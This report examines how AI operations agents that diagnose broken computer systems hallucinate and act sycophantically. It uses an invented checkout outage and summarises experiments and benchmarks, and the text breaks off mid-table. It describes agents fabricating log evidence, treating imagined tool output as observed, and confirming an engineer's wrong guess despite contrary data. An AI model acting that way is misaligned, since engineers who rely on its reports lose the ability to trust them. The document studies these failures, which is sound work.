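# Hallucination and Sycophancy in AI Agents That Diagnose and Operate Live Computer Systems

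## What operations agents do, and what hallucination and sycophancy mean in a diagnosis

Companies that run online services have on-call engineers who keep the services running, answer alarms and end outages. This work is called site reliability engineering (SRE), and many companies now give part of it to operations agents. An operations agent, often sold as an "AI SRE", is a language model that calls tools in a loop to investigate or repair a running computer system. It queries the system's data, names a cause for the problem and, in some installations, applies a fix.

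The cause an agent names may be false. The agent can cite a log entry that does not exist, or drop a correct finding because the engineer in charge prefers another explanation. The usual words for these failures are hallucination and sycophancy, but both need a narrower meaning when applied to diagnosing a broken computer system than when applied to chatbots.

### From alarm to repair

An incident is an outage or degradation of a live service that someone must diagnose and repair. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Monitoring software raises an alarm, and an engineer decides how urgent it is and who should handle it. The responders narrow the problem down to one component, work out what went wrong there, and act to restore service. Later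 the team writes up what happened. Remediation means any action intended to end the incident, such as undoing a release, restarting a service or changing a setting.

Responders rarely see a fault directly, so they work from telemetry, the data a system emits about itself. Logs are text records of events, such as "write failed: no space left". Metrics are numbers over time, such as the percentage of a disk in use. A trace records the path of one request through the services that handle it.

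The alarm usually comes from a component that shows a symptom of the fault, while the fault itself is often elsewhere. This is partly by design. Google Cloud advises teams to move towards alarms on symptoms only, with automation handling the causes that need no human. It also happens because services depend on each other. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a new release of a payment service keeps data in memory without limit. Memory fills, the program keeps pausing to clear it, and calls to the payment service slow down. The checkout service then repeats the calls that took too long, which adds traffic and lengthens the delay until the alarm fires. Such repeated calls and queues can make an affected component look more abnormal than the faulty one.

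The root cause is the fault that started the incident, and the propagation path is the chain of components the fault travels through to produce the symptom. Every fault has some earlier cause, so the search for a root cause has to stop somewhere. Zhao and colleagues stop at the earliest link in the chain where an operator could have acted, and they add that several such causes may combine.

### The checkout incident

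An invented example, the checkout incident, shows the difficulty. An online shop keeps its orders in a database. At 13:52 the database's disk fills up. For the next eight minutes the database holds new orders in memory, and customers notice nothing. At 13:58 the developers release a new version of the checkout service. At 14:00 the database runs out of memory for waiting orders, every checkout request hangs, and the alarm fires on the checkout service. The on-call engineer sees that the release came two minutes before the alarm and suspects it caused the failure.

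Her suspicion is wrong but sensible, because releases do break things, as in the payment example above. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), also uses a service that slows down after a routine deployment as its example of a typical on-call problem. But the release did not contribute to the checkout incident. The root cause is the full disk, the symptom is slow checkout, and the propagation path runs from disk to database to checkout. One query is enough to show this, because the first "no space left" entry in the database's log is at 13:52, six minutes before the release.

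### The agent's loop

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's reliability handbook, describes troubleshooting as repeatedly forming hypotheses about the cause of a failure and trying to test them. An operations agent follows the same pattern, with a language model choosing each step. The model acts on the system only through ordinary software. It writes a request in a fixed format, the software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads next.

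A good run on the checkout incident might go as follows. The agent reads the alert, which gives the service, the time and the size of the delay. It forms a hypothesis, say that the new release is slow, and tests it by querying the traces of a few slow requests. It reads the result and finds that the requests spend nearly all their time waiting for the database. That counts against the hypothesis, so the agent forms another, queries the database's log and disk metrics, and finds that the disk has been full since 13:52. It then draws a conclusion and writes a report for the engineer. The full record of the run, including the reasoning text, tool calls and results, is called its trajectory.

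No script sets the order of the agent's checks. STCLab, which makes software for managing web traffic, runs an open-source agent called HolmesGPT. In an account published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), STCLab's engineers describe how each check depends on what the last one returned. On one database alert, without written guidance, the model pursued three unrelated explanations over more than 20 steps. Choosing checks this way is useful because outages differ. But the final report is generated text, and the basic loop has no step that compares it with the results in the trajectory.

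### Agents that investigate and agents that act

Some agents can only read from a system, while others can also change it. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes both kinds at Google. The company's AI Alert system spends about two minutes gathering context on an alarm and attaches what it finds, with links to the source data. Its AI Operator also selects a remedy, which it carries out alone for minor incidents and submits to a human for critical operations. Google grades autonomy from L0 to L4. At L0, people do everything. At L1, the agent investigates and a person makes any change. At L2, the agent makes the change after a person approves it. At L3, it acts without approval in well-defined situations, and at L4 it manages an incident from start to finish.

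The agent's level determines how much harm a wrong diagnosis can do. If an L1 agent blames the release in the checkout incident, the engineer loses time. An L3 agent with permission to undo releases would remove a harmless new version, and the disk would stay full.

Most agents in the research literature do not change systems themselves. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems and classed 14 as copilots, which offer advice for a human to judge and carry out. Six investigated on their own with read-only access, and two could change a system. Bilal and colleagues likewise found the evidence comparatively strong for diagnosis and much thinner for agents that alter configurations. In an interview in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), the incident specialist Beth Adele Long favoured read-only access during incidents, arguing that any write access powerful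 enough to be useful is probably dangerous too.

Companies already commonly use agents for diagnosis. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. It found that 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke, but over half of all respondents cannot measure how often the agents' answers are correct (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*). Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 decision-makers, found that 68% of organisations had AI in pilots or production for monitoring. It also found that 85% were comfortable with read-only investigation and 52% with fully autonomous repair. In a survey by the network-monitoring firm Riverbed, 77% said their organisation did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval (Kobie,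 2026, *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*).

These figures are self-reported and come from companies that sell monitoring tools, so they give an order of magnitude at best. They also seem inconsistent with an estimate by the research firm Gartner, reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026), that fewer than 5% of enterprises used AI SRE tooling in 2025. A year's growth may explain part of the gap, and differences in what counts as AI SRE tooling probably explain some of it too. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) points out that general coding agents such as Claude Code can already investigate a cluster of servers. An engineer who uses one that way would be counted in Splunk's figure even if her employer had not bought a dedicated product.

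### Hallucination in a diagnosis

In a diagnosis, a hallucination is a statement about the system that the evidence does not support. It takes three forms, all of which can occur in a diagnosis of the checkout incident.

Invented evidence is the crudest form of hallucination. For example, the agent reports that the checkout log contains a burst of errors from the new payment form starting at 13:59, but no such entries exist or the agent never queried that log. Searching the trajectory reveals this, because no returned result contains the quoted errors.

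Misread evidence is a false statement drawn from a real result. Suppose the agent queries the database's disk metric and receives a flat line at 100% from 13:52 onwards. It reports that disk usage is "stable" and rules out the database as the cause. The query was the right one and the number is real, so a reviewer has to open the result and reread it to catch the error.

An unsupported causal claim can rest entirely on true facts. Suppose an agent says, "The release went out at 13:58, latency rose at 14:00, therefore the release caused the slowdown." Both times are correct, but the agent has no evidence connecting the two events, such as a trace that shows slow code in the new version. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, identifies this as the weakness of current models, saying that Claude is very good at going through logs but still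 struggles to tell causation from correlation.

A claim is a hallucination if the evidence the agent retrieved does not support it, even if the claim is true. An agent that has seen only the alert and reports "the database disk is full" has hallucinated, although it happens to be right. A claim is grounded if a reader can trace it to evidence that the agent retrieved and that supports it. A diagnosis can also be wrong without containing a hallucination. For example, an agent without access to the database's telemetry might report that the release is the most likely cause it can find and that it could not examine the database. That diagnosis is mistaken, but it tells the engineer where to look next. The dangerous output is a confident wrong diagnosis, which presents a false root cause without warning that it may be false.

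### Anchoring, sycophancy and the test that separates them

Anchoring means fixing on one early explanation and neglecting others. In the checkout incident, the agent first lists recent changes, finds the release, and then investigates only that. It reads the code changes, the release notes and the checkout service's own log, but never looks at the database. Everything it reports about those sources may be accurate. The mistake is in its choice of queries, so a reviewer who checks the report line by line will find little wrong before the conclusion.

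Sycophancy means adopting or keeping a conclusion because a person favours it, giving their view more weight than their knowledge justifies. The engineer types, "Pretty sure it's the 13:58 release, can you confirm?" and the agent confirms. In a subtler case, the agent has already found the full disk, but after her message it reports that the release filled it. To agree with her, the agent has made an unsupported causal claim that cannot be true, because the disk was full six minutes before the release.

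The last part of the definition matters because engineers know things that telemetry does not contain. If the engineer had written the release herself and knew that it changed how checkout interacts with the database, an agent would be right to take her suspicion seriously and test it first. The agent becomes sycophantic when it gives her view more weight than what she could know justifies, and most clearly when it keeps deferring to her despite evidence that she is wrong.

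Anchoring and sycophancy can produce the same report: "root cause: the 13:58 release". The trajectory may not distinguish them either, because an agent can start with the release on its own or because a person suggested it. An investigator can test for this by running the agent again without the person's suggestion, keeping the alert, model, tools and telemetry the same. If the agent still blames the release, the suggestion wasn't needed to produce the error, but if it now finds the disk, the suggestion made the difference.

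One pair of runs proves little, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose the agent blames the release in 16 of 20 runs that include the engineer's message and in 6 of 20 runs that don't. The message accounts for the ten additional runs, and something else accounts for the other six. Some of those ten may not be sycophancy, because seeing the word "release" early could anchor the model regardless of who wrote it. Another set of runs, with the same sentence in an automated note on the alert, would show how much the effect depends on a person having said it. The comparison also needs recorded telemetry or a rebuilt test system, because the live system changes between runs.

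### Why a diagnosis is hard to check during an outage

Engineers do not run an agent twenty times during an outage that stops customers from paying. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026), which presents a survey by the monitoring company New Relic, reports that more than a third of organisations have a high-impact outage at least weekly and that the average organisation loses about $74 million a year to such outages. Under that pressure a clear answer is attractive, and checking it properly means repeating much of the investigation. STCLab's engineers read their agent's summary in under two minutes, whereas sorting an alert by hand took 15 to 20. Some of the time saved is lost whenever an engineer checks the summary against the data. Pogorelec reports that this effort has become known as the "verification tax".

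The data may also mislead the checker. Systems often store only a sample of traces, logs go missing, and clocks on different machines disagree. If the database's clock ran ten minutes fast, its first "no space left" entry would be stamped 14:02, and this decisive evidence would wrongly suggest that the database ran out of space after the release.

A repair can also make a wrong diagnosis look right. Undoing the release restarts the checkout service and drops all the hanging requests, so checkout looks healthy for a few minutes until new requests pile up. An engineer who sees the graph fall during those minutes could reasonably think the diagnosis was confirmed. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that restarts can reduce delays for a while without removing the fault. They count recovery as complete only when the service and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable state.

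Printing the evidence with the diagnosis helps engineers catch some of these errors. The first engineers to use the log-analysis system in *Log-Insight* (2026) hesitated to act on generated summaries during serious outages. Its reports therefore list the log patterns behind each hypothesis, with the share of failed and successful requests that contain each pattern, and engineers can look these up before acting. This helps them catch invented evidence and, with more effort, misread evidence. It helps much less with anchoring, because the list doesn't show what the agent failed to query.

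Teams' own estimates of how well they catch errors are unreliable. In Splunk's survey, 85% of respondents said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. The 58% figure is probably too high, because teams don't count the invented answers they miss.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Evidence on these failures comes from laboratories, companies and public accounts of outages. Much of the laboratory work uses fault injection, in which researchers break a test system on purpose so that they know the true root cause. Other studies simplify the agent. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), for instance, does this to analyze the agent's intermediate reasoning as well as its final answer.

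| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments on the model's reasoning | Which errors occur in the reasoning, and whether they go with wrong answers | How much they matter in a full agent on a real system |
| Benchmarks with injected faults | How often agents name the wrong cause, and which agents do better | Behaviour under faults that nobody planned |
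| Tests with a planted wrong explanation | How far a suggestion moves the diagnosis | How often real engineers make such suggestions, and how often they are right |
| Reports from teams that run agents | That people use agents on real incidents, and which failures they notice | The failures nobody noticed |
| Public incidents | That a false belief about a system can lead to harm | How often this happens |

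Zhao and colleagues grade evidence in a similar way. Replaying past incidents from a real company gives a more realistic mix of faults than a benchmark does, but it still has the benefit of hindsight. A deployment shows that people use a tool, but not that outages go better. To show that, they require a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harmful side effects. Only two systems in their audit could change anything, and neither had such a comparison. Google has run a comparison for a tool that only suggests a likely cause to the engineer on call. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the tool cut the average time to contain an incident by 10% in A/B tests. That average can improve even if some of the suggested causes are wrong.

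## Controlled experiments that isolate the model's reasoning

When an operations agent blames the wrong component, a log may have gone missing, a tool may have crashed, the agent may have written a bad query, or the model may have reasoned badly about good evidence. These causes are hard to separate on a live system. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, by Evelien Riddell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, isolates the model's reasoning by giving language models pre-sorted evidence and a correct map of the system, so that most of the remaining errors had to come from the model. Riddell's master's thesis, *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), describes the same runs at greater length and adds some figures.

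### The set-up

The researchers took 300 faults from two public collections of fault injections. Of these, 152 come from MicroSS, a small test system with 24 components, ten possible fault locations and five fault types. The other 148 come from the OpenRCA benchmark and a demonstration web shop called Online Boutique, with 60 components, 56 possible fault locations and 15 fault types. Ten of the web shop's faults fill a host machine's disk, much as in the checkout incident.

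The models received alerts instead of raw telemetry. Ordinary software generated an alert for anything unusual: a metric more than three standard deviations from its mean, an abnormally slow or failing call between services, an error message or a rare log line. In the checkout incident, a model would have received a short list of alerts covering the full disk, the "no space left" entry and the slow calls from checkout to the database. It would also have received a map of which services call each other and which machine each one runs on. The researchers drew these maps by hand from the systems' documentation, and Riddell notes that a company would have to generate them automatically, probably with more errors.

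From this material the model had to produce three ranked hypotheses. Each named a component, a type of fault, a propagation path through the map and a justification. The models worked in three ways:

- **Single pass.** The model reads all the alerts and the whole map at once and answers without using tools.
- **Agent loop.** The model reads the alerts and looks up parts of the map with simple tools, in the same kind of loop as an operations agent. Researchers call this loop ReAct.
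- **Plan first.** The model writes a plan, carries it out step by step with the same tools, and revises it along the way.

The six models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers chose such models because companies may not want to send their telemetry to an outside provider. The models ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), to Command R+, with 104 billion. The others were Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that cannot call tools and so ran only in a single pass. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

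### Accuracy against guessing

Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters was the best model at naming both the faulty component and the type of fault.

| Qwen 3 (32B) | Random guess | Single pass | Agent loop | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS: component right in first answer | 10% | 36% | 35% | 29% |
| MicroSS: component and type right in first answer | 2% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| MicroSS: both right in any of three answers | 6% | 36% | 35% | 30% |
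| Online Boutique: component right in first answer | 2% | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| Online Boutique: component and type right in first answer | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Online Boutique: both right in any of three answers | 0.4% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

These figures are low for a model that was given all the relevant alerts. On Online Boutique, part of the difficulty was combining the right component and the right type in one answer. In the agent loop, Qwen 3 named the right component in at least one of its three answers in 24% of runs and the right type in 25%, but it named both in the same answer in only 9%.

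On MicroSS, random guessing is also a weak baseline. By the researchers' counts, 40 of the 152 faults are session timeouts in one of two places, and 36 are missing files in one of two places. Someone who knew this could give the same three answers every time (both session timeouts and the more common missing-file fault) and be right in at least 58 cases, or 38%, compared with 36% for the best model. The models did not know the counts, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but it suggests that beating chance here means less than it seems to.

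### Whether an agent loop helps

An agent loop often did no better than a single pass, even though it lets the model follow up on what it finds. For Qwen 3 (32B) on MicroSS, the two were about equal, and planning first was worse. Small models showed the largest declines. Llama 3.2 had the right component among its three answers in 31% of single-pass runs on MicroSS, 23% of loop runs and 5% of plan-first runs. Errors such as hitting the step limit ended 77% of its plan-first runs and 87% of the smallest Qwen model's. The extra steps also made the average run longer than a single pass, by 40% for the loop and 354% for planning first. Riddell calls this the "agentic tax" and suggests that below some level of ability, a model's effort goes into managing the procedure.

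The loop did help the smallest Qwen model on Online Boutique, where its rate of finding the faulty component in three answers rose from 19% to 33%. Loops also helped some models give a propagation path that exists on the map. For Llama 3.3 on MicroSS, the share of runs with such a path in the three answers rose from 61% in a single pass to 73% in the loop and 78% with planning. But this measure checks only that the links exist, not that the fault travelled along them, so a diagnosis that wrongly blamed the checkout service could pass.

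The loop could also add little in this design, because a single-pass model already had every alert and the complete map, and the tools could only return pieces of the same material. Operations agents use loops because a large company's telemetry does not fit into one prompt, and the researchers accept that supplying everything in advance becomes infeasible as systems grow.

A retest with newer models and raw telemetry had the opposite result. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 on 90 injected faults from eight public datasets. It compared a single call, in which the model reads one package of evidence selected by fixed rules, with two loops that leave every step to the model. In one loop, the model queries the telemetry in the database language SQL. The other uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes its own analysis programs.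 The table gives the share of cases in which the first answer was the right component.

| Model | Single call | SQL loop | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% | 71% | not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 58% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | not run | 87% |

The loops did better than the single call on every model, though the gap for GPT-6 Astra is only four cases out of 90. The models were much stronger than in the earlier experiment, and the loops could now find evidence that the single call lacked. The results don't show how much each change contributed. The extra evidence probably matters, because GPT-6 Luna failed all three attempts on 26% of the cases with the single call, compared with 14% to 16% with the loops. The loops also no longer cost more money. With Luna, the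 SQL loop cost about one cent per case and the single call about five, because the provider charges less for text that a model has already processed.

The two experiments agree more closely on imposed structure. Bi and colleagues also ran five published diagnosis agents whose programs fix some of the steps, and their average scores ranged from 16% to 53%. One case shows how fixed steps can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A service called inventory stopped accepting connections. It logged no errors and stopped receiving requests, while the cart service that depended on it filled its log with "connection refused". Running on Luna, the single call and both free loops correctly identified inventory as the cause. An agent called Flow-of-Action, on the same model, chose a written procedure with no step for reading logs and wrongly named the cart service. Nobody has yet removed the steps from one of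 these agents and run it again, so it is still unknown whether fixed steps cause the lower scores in general.

The retest also shows that the accuracy figures in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* are out of date. On 14 cases from the first version of OpenRCA, which is also the source of the Online Boutique faults, the single call averaged 56% and Codex averaged 66%. The best of the older models got the component right in its first answer in 11% of Online Boutique runs. The cases differ, and Bi and colleagues removed faulty cases, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

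### Extra telemetry that made diagnoses worse

The Waterloo researchers repeated the runs, leaving out one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, models found the right component less often, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, they were worse at naming the type of fault, by up to 13 points. Leaving out traces often improved the results. The share of valid propagation paths rose by up to 28 points, and the share of fully correct hypotheses rose by up to about 7.

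The researchers think the many noisy trace alerts drew the models' attention to which service calls which. A model that focuses on calls can overlook that two services share a failing machine. Traces can still help with diagnosis, and in the checkout incident they ruled out the new release as the cause. But a list of every abnormally slow call is much cruder evidence, because one slow database slows every call that passes through it. Riddell recommends giving the model a summary that, for example, names the service where the delay arises.

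### Sixteen reasoning failures

To find out how the reasoning went wrong, the researchers read 30 outputs closely and drafted a list of recurring mistakes. They revised the list over seven rounds. In each, a person and a language model separately labelled 20 new outputs, and the researchers used the results to make the definitions more precise. The final list has 16 types of failure. GPT-5, which was not one of the models being tested, then used it to label 3,073 trajectories.

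The table groups the failures by the terms introduced for the checkout incident. The examples paraphrase those in GPT-5's instructions, except the one for insufficient evidence, which is invented. The percentages come from Riddell and give the share of judged runs with each failure.

| Kind | Failure | Example | Single pass | Agent loop | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Fabricated evidence | Cites a disk alert that is not among the alerts | 52% | 44% | 45% |
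| Invented evidence | Simulated tool output | Assumes what a log would show, then treats it as observed | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| Misread evidence | Metric misread | Takes falling memory use as a sign of a memory leak | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Misread evidence | Arithmetic error | Reports a 20% rise as 200% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Misread evidence | Observer blamed | A service logs an error in another service and gets the blame | 14% | 15% | 14% |
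| Unsupported causal claim | Wrong time order | Blames a 12:20 backup for trouble that began at 12:15 | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| Unsupported causal claim | Spurious cause | Blames a machine for delays in a service that does not run on it | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| Unsupported causal claim | Unjustified precision | Blames one copy of a service when all copies raise alerts | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Unsupported causal claim | Insufficient evidence | Declares a disk full after one slow write | 85% | 85% | 70% |
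| Unsupported causal claim | Invalid inference | Concludes from one failed login that the whole service is down | 12% | 21% | 20% |
| Anchoring and neglected evidence | Anchoring | Settles on memory and ignores network and disk alerts | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Anchoring and neglected evidence | Arbitrary choice of evidence | Investigates one copy of a service when another had the same alerts earlier | 28% | 36% | 34% |
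| Anchoring and neglected evidence | Failure to update | Keeps blaming a cache after a tool shows it is healthy | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Loss of progress or consistency | Excessive speculation | Theorises about the map without looking anything up | 0% | 22% | 21% |
| Loss of progress or consistency | Stalled repetition | Restates the same plan in reply after reply | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| Loss of progress or consistency | Contradiction | Reports no server errors, then several | 15% | 15% | 28% |

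Fabricated evidence appeared in nearly half of the runs, which is striking because every alert was in the prompt and the model had no missing information to fill in. That figure overstates the risk for any one diagnosis, because a run counts if the failure appears in any of its three hypotheses, and the third is often filler. The rates for some other failures may be too low, because once GPT-5 found fabricated evidence in a hypothesis, it skipped the remaining checks on that hypothesis. Anchoring rose sharply from single pass to loop partly because of how it was defined, since GPT-5 could flag it only where the model had some opportunity to explore.

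To check the labels, two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the judged trajectories and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, on a scale where 0 means the raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree completely. That is very high agreement, but 30 trajectories contain few examples of the rarer failures. GPT-5 also had the true root cause of each case when it judged the trajectories. It was instructed not to flag a failure just because the answer was wrong, but having the correct answer may still have biased its judgement, which would make the link between failures and wrong answers look stronger than it is.

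### Which failures go with wrong answers

The researchers measured the link between a given failure and correctness in two ways. Let p₁ be the share of runs with the failure that were correct, and p₀ the share of runs without it that were correct.

- Risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- Relative risk = p₁ / p₀

Suppose 35% of runs without anchoring are correct, compared with 18% of runs with anchoring. The risk difference is 0.18 − 0.35 = −0.17, so anchored runs are correct 17 percentage points less often. The relative risk is 0.18 / 0.35 = 0.51, so anchored runs are about half as likely to be correct. A failure with no connection to accuracy would have a risk difference of 0 and a relative risk of 1.

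Both numbers are useful because the risk difference depends on how accurate the runs without the failure were. If only 4% of those runs are correct, the difference cannot fall below −0.04, even if every run with the failure is wrong. Risk differences were mostly closer to zero in the loop and plan-first runs than in the single pass. The researchers suggest that repeated steps dilute the effect of any one failure. But plan-first runs were also less accurate overall, which limited how much a failure could lower their accuracy.

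Anchoring, stalled repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update stood out as predictors of a wrong component, a wrong type or a wrong overall hypothesis. Each had a risk difference below −0.15 and a relative risk below 0.55. The figures for failure to update rest on few runs, probably about 45 in the loop and 120 with planning, estimated from its share of the judged runs. For propagation paths, the strongest predictors were simulated tool output, excessive speculation and stalled repetition, with relative risks below 0.32. This makes sense because a model that doesn't look up the links in the map has to guess them.

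All four of the main predictors concern how the model searched and what it did with the results. Neither fabricated evidence nor insufficient evidence is among them. Insufficient evidence is the most common failure, but it occurs in 85% of runs, so it does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can also name the right component and support it with an alert that does not exist, which Riddell calls being right for the wrong reasons. An engineer reading a finished diagnosis would miss most of the failures that best predicted a wrong answer, because they are visible only in the trajectory.

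### Why some failures seemed to help

Two failures, insufficient evidence and blaming the service that merely observed a problem, had a positive risk difference, meaning that runs with them were correct more often than runs without them. This happened because the researchers counted a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as having a failure if any of the three contained one. Suppose a model correctly gives the full disk as its first answer to the checkout incident. It must still give two more, so it adds a network fault and a memory fault with little to support them. The run then counts as correct and as having insufficient evidence. The researchers saw models give poorly supported second and third answers in this way.

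In the agent loop, runs with simulated tool output or excessive speculation were about one and a half times as likely to be correct as runs without that failure. With planning first, they were less than a quarter as likely. Crashes explain much of the plan-first result, since 69% of plan-first runs with simulated output and 81% of those with speculation also ended in an execution error, compared with 7% and 0.5% in the loop. The higher accuracy in the loop may come from pooling results across models. The Qwen models had some of the highest rates of procedural failures like these and were also among the most accurate, so a speculating run was more likely to be a Qwen run. The researchers did not test this explanation.

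### Association, cause and newer models

The same problem affects the four strong predictors. Faint or misleading alerts may cause a model both to repeat itself and to give a wrong answer, and stopping the repetition would not supply the missing evidence. Showing that anchoring causes errors would require changing the anchoring alone, for example by making a random half of the runs explore several alternatives before answering. The researchers propose measures of this kind but did not test them. Their cases also contain one fault each, whereas real outages can have several at once, with overlapping alerts.

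The thesis covers the same six models, so it does not test whether the results hold for stronger ones. Bi and colleagues cite the list of failures but did not label their own runs with it, so it is unclear how often current models anchor or stall on this task. One of their results suggests that models may still have trouble using evidence. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the models made more queries, but accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points, and the extra queries mostly did not change the answer. Replacing Luna with Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points with fewer queries.

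Other researchers have found similar failures with different methods. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) reviews 100 wrong diagnoses by a simple agent loop. In 57, the model stopped before it reached the true cause. In the other 43, it found signs of the cause, but they were lost among weaker or irrelevant evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that retrieve useful evidence and then misread it or give it too little weight. The paper presents those trajectories as selected illustrations and does not estimate how common the problem is. The agent's design may also contribute to these failures. According to Bi and colleagues, *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces recurrent errors to the structure that agents share rather than to the model.

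Models also fail to update their conclusions outside operations. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise a conclusion given new facts, found confirmation bias in nearly every model, though one showed almost none. Several models correctly labelled a new fact as weakening the conclusion but still affirmed the conclusion in the same reply. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks in general, 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These rates are far higher than the 5% to 13% in the Waterloo runs, but they are not directly comparable, because the Waterloo figure includes successful runs and counts only cases where the model made a specific claim and kept it after the evidence went against it.

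## Benchmarks that count how often agents name the wrong cause

A typical benchmark for operations agents uses fault injection, in which researchers deliberately break part of a system and record what they broke. They then let an agent investigate and compare the cause it names with their record. This gives a rate of wrong diagnoses, but only a rough measure of how often agents are confidently wrong, because most of these tests give no credit for saying "I could not find out" and do not record how sure the agent was.

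IBM's *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an early example, has 102 scenarios covering reliability, security compliance and cost control. The agents tested resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios. In May 2026 IBM and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched a version called ITBench-AA, which covers only diagnosis and deducts points for false causes.

### How ITBench-AA scores a diagnosis

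Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on 59 incidents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Forty incidents are public and 19 are private, so models are less likely to have seen the private ones' answers in training. Each incident is a folder of saved alerts, events, logs, metrics and traces, with a map of the system. The agent searches the folder with shell commands for up to 100 turns and then submits a list of the components it holds responsible. In one published incident, customers cannot reach a web shop. The agent narrows the failure to traffic at the shop's front end, reads the configuration files and finds a network policy that blocks that traffic.

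An incident can have several independent root causes. The scoring rule is called average precision at full recall:

- If the list omits any true cause, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score is the number of true causes divided by the number of causes named.

In the checkout incident, the only true cause is the database's full disk, so the rule would work as follows.

| Causes the agent names | Score |
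|---|---|
| Full disk | 1 |
| Full disk, new release | 1/2 |
| Full disk, new release, database, checkout service | 1/4 |
| New release | 0 |
| None, because it could not tell | 0 |

Each model attempts each incident three times, and its score is the average over all 177 runs. At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%.

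Different kinds of error can produce the same average score, so the share of wrong diagnoses can't be calculated from a score of 47%. If every incident had one cause, a model could score 47% by giving a perfect answer in 47% of runs and missing the cause in the rest. It could also do so by finding the cause in 94% of runs and adding one false cause each time. The first model would mislead an engineer about half the time, while the second would nearly always leave the engineer with two suspects to check, one of them right. A confident wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, so the average doesn't separate those either.

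### Longer investigations and extra causes

Models that investigated longer did not score higher. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident and scored 46%. Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis explains that models which over-investigate tend to add false causes to their lists.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between different models, and a weaker model may both take more turns and answer less accurately. Short runs don't guarantee a good score either. In November, GPT-6 Astra averaged the fewest turns, 12.9, but was not among the top three. A fairer test would give one model different turn limits. The closest evidence comes from Bi and colleagues, who found that more reasoning effort led to more queries and slightly better accuracy. This suggests that extra investigation brings little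 benefit, but not that it does harm.

Some of the causes counted as false are also partly right. IBM's account of the launch describes two kinds of wrongly added component. One is a symptom that occurred at the same time, and blaming it is a real diagnostic error. The other is the machinery that broke the system, such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, a tool for injecting faults. Artificial Analysis counts this as a false cause even if the agent also names the right component. But the controller did start the fault, so an agent that traces the fault back to it has reasoned correctly about the test cluster. Production outages would rarely involve such a controller, so this part of the deduction is a poor measure of the errors agents would make in production. It may affect a minority of cases, since Chaos Mesh schedules drive 6 of the 36 reliability scenarios in the original ITBench, according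 to *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026).

### What went wrong in 310 runs

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) labels the failures in 310 trajectories from ITBench's reliability scenarios, all produced by an agent built with Codex and running on three different models. The labels come from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failures that researchers drew up from more than 1,600 trajectories of various agent systems. The list covers flaws in the agent's design (such as losing the conversation history), in its communication (such as guessing when it should ask) and in how it checks its own work.

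| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
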